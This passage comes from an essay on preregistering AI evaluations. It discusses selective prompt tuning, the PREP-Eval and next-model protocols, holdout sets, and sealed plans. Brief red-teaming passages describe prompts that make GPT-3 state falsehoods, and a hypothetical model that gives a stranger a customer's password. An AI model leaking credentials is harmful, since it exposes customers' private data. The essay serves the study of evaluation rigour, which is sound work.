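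After reading the scores from the third test, the researchers discovered that the registered scoring program kept only the first item when a response was a list, which unfairly penalised the simplest rival. Correcting this cut their system's lead over that rival from 41 points to 11. They give both figures and mark the correction as made after the fact. Their system still lost to one method by about 20 points when both used the model Llama. Separate records preserved this result, and the body of the paper explains it at length, but the abstract, where most readers would look, mentions only two methods that the system beat.

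The paper also gives a small example of why run logs should be complete. One rival method scored −46.3 in a run where 1,992 items had failed for technical reasons, and −55.9 once the researchers completed the run. Anyone who had kept only the first score, without a count of the failed items, would have overrated the method by 9.6 points.

### What a separate file can't do

An observation can still influence an evaluator who has put it in a different file. Participants in the false-story experiments were still influenced by a story after learning that it was irrelevant, and an evaluator who has written "1 to 1" beside a failure may go on worrying about it. The entry for confidence after the note helps a little, because when the fresh test comes back, the evaluator can start from the written 10% instead of from however they feel by then.

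A colleague who judges the findings without reading the notes can miss evidence. Suppose the colleague learns only that somebody ran check 14 and it failed. Without the note, check 14 is one of twenty and probably not the sensitive one, so its failure favours a fault by less than 2 to 1. The colleague's confidence that there is a fault should then rise from 10% to about 16%, whereas with the note it should rise to 59%. Each finding therefore needs a reference to the note that prompted it, and a colleague who wants to check the evaluator's confidence should work through both records in order.

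Nobody seems to have tested directly whether keeping two records reduces drift. The evidence above covers only the practices used alongside it. The two AI papers come from researchers who chose to work this way and who might have been just as careful with a single notebook. Keeping two files also takes effort, and an evaluator tired of paperwork may stop writing notes at all, which would be worse than putting them in the wrong file.

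A strict rule can also delay a warning. On the evening before Challenger's last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of an earlier flight on which the O-rings were badly damaged. A warm launch had also caused some damage, so the engineers couldn't prove that cold was to blame. NASA officials challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. Under the two-record rule, much of the engineers' evidence would have counted as exploratory notes.

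An observation too weak to report as a finding can still be a reason to act, so teams should use a separate standard for action. Suppose an odd observation is three times as likely if the system has a dangerous fault as if it doesn't, and raises the probability of a fault from 1% to about 3%. That is far too low to report the system as faulty. But if an accident would be fifty times as bad as a delay, the expected harm from going ahead has risen from half that of a delay to about one and a half times, so it is now better to wait. A team can therefore send any note about possible serious harm to whoever decides on the launch, on the day it is written and still labelled as a note. Most of these warnings will come to nothing, and people will soon stop reading them unless the team also records what became of each one.

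## Preregistration applied to AI evaluations

An evaluator of an AI model can reword a question and have new results within a minute, for pennies. Trying another version is slower and more expensive in fields such as psychology, where it means recruiting more participants, or rocket engineering, where it means waiting for the next launch. Time and money therefore don't limit how many versions AI evaluators try, and nobody else sees the versions that didn't work.

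*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) compares three kinds of research. Experiments on people give researchers many choices, but each extra version takes weeks and costs money. Standard AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a fixed scoring rule, take little time or money to rerun but give researchers few choices. Experiments on how AI models behave also take little time or money, and they leave nearly every choice to the researcher. Vaccaro lists 31 choices, such as which model to test, how to word the prompt, how long the model may reason before answering, and whether to ask again when it refuses.

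### One experiment in 2,430 versions

To show how much these choices can matter, Vaccaro tested AI models for anchoring, which is the tendency to let a number one has just seen pull one's estimate towards it. The test combined nine models, three system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a question), three distances for the anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers:

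9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430

Vaccaro scored each version on an index where zero means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher who chose which versions to publish could report that AI models anchor like people, don't anchor at all, or move away from the anchor.

Vaccaro offers this as an illustration and draws no conclusion about anchoring. Some of the spread may be harmless, since the nine models may really differ. A researcher who averaged over all five questions would also see less variation than one who picked a single question.

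The more worrying possibility is that a finding looks robust when it isn't. A researcher could report that three models from three different companies all show human-like anchoring, without mentioning the models that didn't. Suppose each model appears to show an effect 80% of the time if the effect is real and 30% of the time if it isn't, independently of the others. If a researcher names three models in advance and all three show it, the evidence favours a real effect by 19 to 1. If the researcher tests six and reports three that showed it, the ratio is below 4 to 1, because at least three of the six will appear to show the effect 26% of the time even if it isn't real.

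The economist John Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because cost used to discourage people from searching for a result. In Horton's favour, a sceptical reader can also rerun the experiment for a dollar with different wording, which would be a better check than any plan. But published code reproduces only the version that worked, and Vaccaro doubts that busy reviewers will often look for the others.

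### What the plan has to fix

Vaccaro proposes a template for these experiments, which adds several entries to an ordinary preregistration.

| What the researcher records | Why it matters with AI models |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, settings and date of access | A company can change a model without changing its name |
| Full text of every prompt | Small changes in wording can change the answers |
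| How many prompts and models the researcher tried in pilot runs, and whether the results shaped the hypothesis | The registered prompt may be the one that happened to work |
| What to do with refusals and unreadable answers | Dropping, retrying or scoring them can change the result |
| Version and instructions of any AI judge | Different judges can score the same answers differently |
| Every model and prompt in a robustness check | The researcher can't quietly leave out the ones that disagreed |
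| Rules for changing the design partway | An invented adjustment could otherwise look like a planned one |

The last entry allows a plan to have stages. In Vaccaro's example, the researcher will give the model a longer context if pilot accuracy falls below 20%, and will switch to harder questions from a reserve set if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%.

The entry on pilot runs is the most important addition. If a researcher tried fifteen prompts before choosing one, readers should know about the other fourteen, because the researcher may have chosen the one that gave the expected answer. Trying several prompts is not necessarily wrong, since researchers need to check whether a model answers the question they meant to ask.

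A prompt may work in a pilot by luck, and disclosing the pilot alerts readers to this risk without removing it. In an experiment on people, the registered run uses new participants, so such a prompt will usually fail. An AI model may repeat its pilot answers, so the researcher needs new questions, as in any fresh test of an exploratory finding.

Researchers using the template also declare that they haven't started collecting data. This is hard to check, because someone could run the whole experiment and then register it the same day. Vaccaro accepts that dishonest people can lie on the form, but thinks a written record makes lying riskier.

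The evidence Vaccaro cites for preregistration comes from research on people. It includes the comparison by van den Akker and colleagues, described earlier, which found almost the same share of positive results with and without preregistration. No one has tested whether the template would make AI experiments more reliable.

### A protocol for a whole evaluation

Vaccaro's template is for researchers running experiments, while *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, offers a protocol for anyone who evaluates an AI system, especially small teams without an established procedure. The protocol adapts the structure of a widely used guide to data-mining projects and adds two points at which evaluators register their work.

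| Phase | What the evaluators do | What they put on record |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals | Decide why they are testing, what they are testing, and what would count as success | Purpose, success criteria, resources and risks |
| 2. Design | Compare the available methods, choose one and specify the analysis | Reasons for each choice |
| 3. Plan | Write a project plan and ask colleagues to review it | **First registration:** everything so far, with a time stamp |
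| 4. Data collection | Run pilots, then the full test, then clean the data | Any changes the pilots led to |
| 5. Analysis | Look over the data, run the planned analysis and check its assumptions | Any changes to the analysis, with reasons |
| 6. Conclusions | Draw conclusions, review the process and decide what to do next | **Second registration:** the final report, with every deviation explained |

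Evaluators can return to an earlier phase when something goes wrong. For instance, if they can't find a suitable benchmark in phase 2, they may need to rethink the goals they set in phase 1. Carro and colleagues suggest using version-control software, which stores each draft of a file with its date, so readers can see when each change happened.

PREP-Eval puts pilots after registration, whereas Vaccaro expects researchers to run them beforehand and describe them in the plan. Under PREP-Eval, a change made after a pilot is therefore a deviation from a dated document, which is easier to check than a researcher's memory of fifteen prompts. But evaluators often try out a system informally before writing any plan, and they should disclose those trials too.

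In Phase 5, the evaluators explore the data before running the planned analysis, and may then change the analysis or the rules for excluding data, provided they explain why. Also reporting the result under the original plan would let readers see how much the change affected the result.

One of the six examples Carro and colleagues work through is a red-teaming exercise, in which testers act as adversaries and try to make a system fail. The testers wanted to find prompts that reliably made a version of GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, produce obviously false statements. The protocol's first phase makes this goal measurable. About 30% of the model's statements on well-known facts were already false, so the testers would succeed if they found prompts that raised the figure above 70%. The prompts also had to be diverse, but the testers had no measure of diversity, so they could have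 decided after the search that whatever they found was diverse enough.

Carro and colleagues wrote up the exercise in this form after it had taken place, using a paper that other researchers published in 2023. The example therefore shows that the protocol can fit red-teaming, but not that a plan would have changed what the testers did or concluded.

### Registering for a model that doesn't exist yet

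A preregistration protects against selection because the data don't exist when the researcher writes the plan. With a released AI model, the researcher can generate data in seconds, before writing the plan. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose that researchers develop a procedure on current models, register it with a rule for which future models qualify, and run it on the first qualifying model to be released. Nobody can have tuned the procedure to that model, except perhaps staff at the company building it.

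The rule for including models has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply. Researchers might specify certain companies, a maximum price and a minimum benchmark score, and decide in advance what to do if a new kind of model appears or if too many of a model's answers are unreadable.

Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks in which they knew there was no effect to find. In one, models judged whether people or AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020. Chatbots that could write such reviews were not yet widely available, so the correct share of AI reviews was zero. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged on which day the person had eaten less. The person had eaten less on the second day in about half the pairs.

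Thomas and colleagues tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models from four companies. Some combinations used a leading prompt, such as one that described a diet programme as promising, and others changed only the settings or asked about ten items at once. They counted a combination as successful if it produced a false effect of at least three percentage points. They then checked whether the same combination also produced a false effect on the next model.

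| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0% written by AI | Second day lower in 50% of pairs |
| Counted as a false effect | 3% or more | 53% or more |
| Valid combinations of model and configuration with a false effect | 23 of 197 (12%) | 44 of 184 (24%) |
| False effects that disappeared on the next model | 17 of 23 (73.9%) | 32 of 44 (72.7%) |

The protocol would have blocked the cases in the last row. We can judge that result by comparing it with how often a blindly chosen configuration would have failed. For the food diaries, that rate is 76%, so a configuration that had worked on one model was no more likely than any other to work on the next. No protocol of this kind could be expected to do much better. For the peer reviews, a blind choice would have failed 88% of the time, so a manipulator kept some advantage. For example, asking about ten reviews at once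 produced a false effect on three successive models.

Many of the 44 false effects in the food diaries probably arose by chance. With 100 pairs, random guessing scores 53% or higher about 31% of the time. Only two of the 44 reached 59%, the threshold Thomas and colleagues give for significance at the 5% level. Chance results tend to disappear on any repeat, so the experiment is weaker evidence about strong manipulations, which might survive a change of model more often.

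Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered the study on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven configurations had produced false effects on the previous model, GPT 5.4, and six of them did not do so on Grok 4.20. GPT 5.4 was so new that it wasn't on the registered list of pilot models. The result is slightly better if GPT 5.3 is the starting point, because all five of its false effects disappear on Grok 4.20. Either way, the study tested only one new model.

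A result that survives the protocol is modest evidence that the effect is real. If a real effect would appear on the next model 80% of the time, and a manipulated one appears about 27% of the time, a surviving result favours a real effect by about 3 to 1. Without the protocol, a determined manipulator can almost always find a supporting result, so the ratio is close to 1 and the result is nearly worthless as evidence.

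A safeguard could also hide real effects. To check this, Thomas and colleagues resampled the food diaries so that the second day really was lower in, for example, 70% of pairs. The next model detected such effects about as often as a second measurement with the same model did. The delay is also short: someone who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited about two weeks on average for an eligible model.

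The larger drawback is that the confirmatory result comes from a different model than the one the researcher explored. This hardly matters when the model is only an instrument, as when a researcher uses it to sort peer reviews. But an evaluator deciding whether a particular model is safe to release needs to know about that model. If the evaluator suspects a fault in it, registers a test, and runs the test on the next model, a pass could mean either that the suspicion was wrong or that only the old model has the fault. The evaluator would do better to test the same model with new questions.

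### Official guidance

*Best Practice* is a July 2026 guide for outside evaluators, published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. Its main protection is to keep some questions back for the final result. Evaluators divide a benchmark into three sets with no questions in common. They use a handful of questions to get familiar with the model, 70–80% to tune prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final result. They shouldn't look at the last set until they have finished tuning. The network describes tuning on the same questions that supply the final score as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in evaluation.

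Using part of a benchmark for tuning makes the final result less precise. If a benchmark has 200 questions and the evaluator keeps 50 for the final test, a run with no failures puts a 95% upper bound of about 6% on the failure rate, by the rule of three. With all 200 questions, the bound would be 1.5%. The network treats its percentages as a rule of thumb, and a very large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning.

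The network also wants evaluators to record what they changed between runs, why, and what effect it had, including the settings they discarded, and to label each run as debugging, development or final. Labelling runs this way resembles keeping exploratory notes apart from reported findings, and it would expose an evaluator who reported a lucky development run as a final one.

The guide's glossary calls preregistration best practice. Under its unusual definition, evaluators write, review and approve the experiments and draft reports of the results before they get access to the model. Drafting a report early forces people to decide what they would say about a good or a bad score. But the definition doesn't require a public record or an independent time stamp, so outsiders may have to trust the evaluators' account of what the plan said.

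The guide builds on AI 800-2, a draft by the US standards agency NIST on testing language models with automated benchmarks. NIST invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026 in a notice titled *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The agency says there that consistent practices are only beginning to emerge and that it hopes evaluators will adopt them voluntarily.

### How many evaluations have a plan?

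In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) combined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 AI models on 635 benchmarks into a public database and counted how often each piece of documentation was present. The field for a link to a preregistration was empty for all 635 benchmarks.

The empty preregistration field does not show that nobody preregisters AI evaluations. The database draws on leaderboards and similar sources, where there is little reason to mention a plan, and Reuel and colleagues deliberately left decisions made before a test to separate registries. They report only one other field as empty throughout, the one that shows whether a benchmark is still maintained. Developers must fill in that field themselves, and the preregistration field may be empty for the same reason. *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*, on the EvalEval Coalition's website, describes an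 empty field as "a claim not made" rather than an error.

Some AI research is preregistered, including several of the studies described in earlier sections. Carro and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute uses preregistration to speed up its evaluations, and Reuel and colleagues preregistered the literature review behind their database. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, has a public plan and a list of departures from it. According to its methods section, the plan's time stamp is earlier than the paper's release. That doesn't establish that the plan came before the data, which readers of any preregistered study also need to know.

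The database's other figures are easier to interpret, and suggest that basic details of the tests are missing as well as plans. For 96.5% of results, the record lacks at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of an answer. When a developer and an outsider both tested the same model on the same benchmark, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers' contained none. Even if every evaluator registered a plan, readers often couldn't tell from the published record whether the evaluator had followed it.

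Only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one source. Among 181 sets of results from different organisations, 94 differed by more than five percentage points. Some of these gaps may reflect different settings rather than selective reporting, but nobody can tell which ones without knowing the settings.

### Plans that go out of date

New models arrive so often that a plan for testing one can be out of date before anyone approves it. A company may also withdraw or alter a model during the study. A prompt that worked well on the old model may work badly on the new one, and a low score would then be weak evidence of what the new model can do.

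Evaluators can deal with much of this by registering a rule instead of a fixed choice. Examples include Thomas and colleagues' rule for eligible models and Vaccaro's rule for switching to harder questions. A plan could also allow two days of prompt tuning for each new model, on the tuning questions only. If something happens that no rule covers, the evaluator can add a dated amendment. This does little damage if it is written before anyone sees the final results, but a later amendment makes the affected analysis exploratory.

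Carro and colleagues concede that PREP-Eval doesn't suit evaluations with very short deadlines or routine ones whose methods are already standard. They recommend it mainly when others will rely on the results as evidence, such as in an audit.

### Plans that reveal the questions

Publishing a full plan can spoil the test, because a developer might train a model on the questions, either on purpose or by collecting them with the rest of the web. The model would then score higher than it would on unseen questions. Vaccaro's requirement to include every prompt in full makes this more likely if the plan is public from the start.

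Carro and colleagues allow evaluators to keep the plan private or share it only with a trusted outsider, such as a review board. Evaluators can also publish a hash of the plan, like the one Pham and Tran made of their files, and release the plan after the test. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the questions, but if the plan is short, evaluators need to add random characters before hashing it. Otherwise someone could guess its contents and check each guess against the hash. Or they can publish everything except the questions, along with a hash of the file that contains them.

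Sealed plans create a new way to cheat, because an evaluator can seal several and open only the one that worked. If each manipulated study independently had a 27% chance of surviving the next-model protocol, someone who registered four would have about a 72% chance that at least one survived. Thomas and colleagues point out that some registries already limit this. AsPredicted flags and blocks nearly identical plans, and the Open Science Framework makes every plan public after a set period. A public count of how many plans each evaluator has sealed would also help, since readers could ask what happened to the unopened plans.

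### Faults that nobody predicted

Testers sometimes find a serious fault by talking to a model for hours and following up whatever looks odd. They can't describe such a fault in advance, and Carro and colleagues accept that their protocol is a poor fit for purely exploratory work. Vaccaro gives the usual advice for exploratory notes, which is to report the discovery as exploratory and register a follow-up test where one is needed.

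A transcript in which a model gives a stranger a customer's password is enough to show that this can happen, and a registered follow-up would add nothing. Testers need one if they want to say how often it happens. If they try 2,000 prompts, find ten that work, and rerun those ten successfully, they could report a success rate of 100%, although only 0.5% of the original prompts worked. In a registered follow-up, they would state beforehand where the new prompts will come from. This fits Carro and colleagues' view that red-teamers should estimate how likely and how harmful a system's faults are, instead of just collecting as many as they can.

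A plan is also useful when testers find nothing. A report that they "found no serious faults" could describe an afternoon's work or a month's. Testers can't list unknown faults in advance, but they can fix the number of testers, the hours and the definition of "serious". Suppose past exercises suggest that a search of this size finds a serious fault in 70% of the systems that have one. Finding nothing is then about 3.3 times as likely if the system has no serious fault as if it has one. Nobody can calculate that ratio if the testers can stop as soon as they feel reassured.
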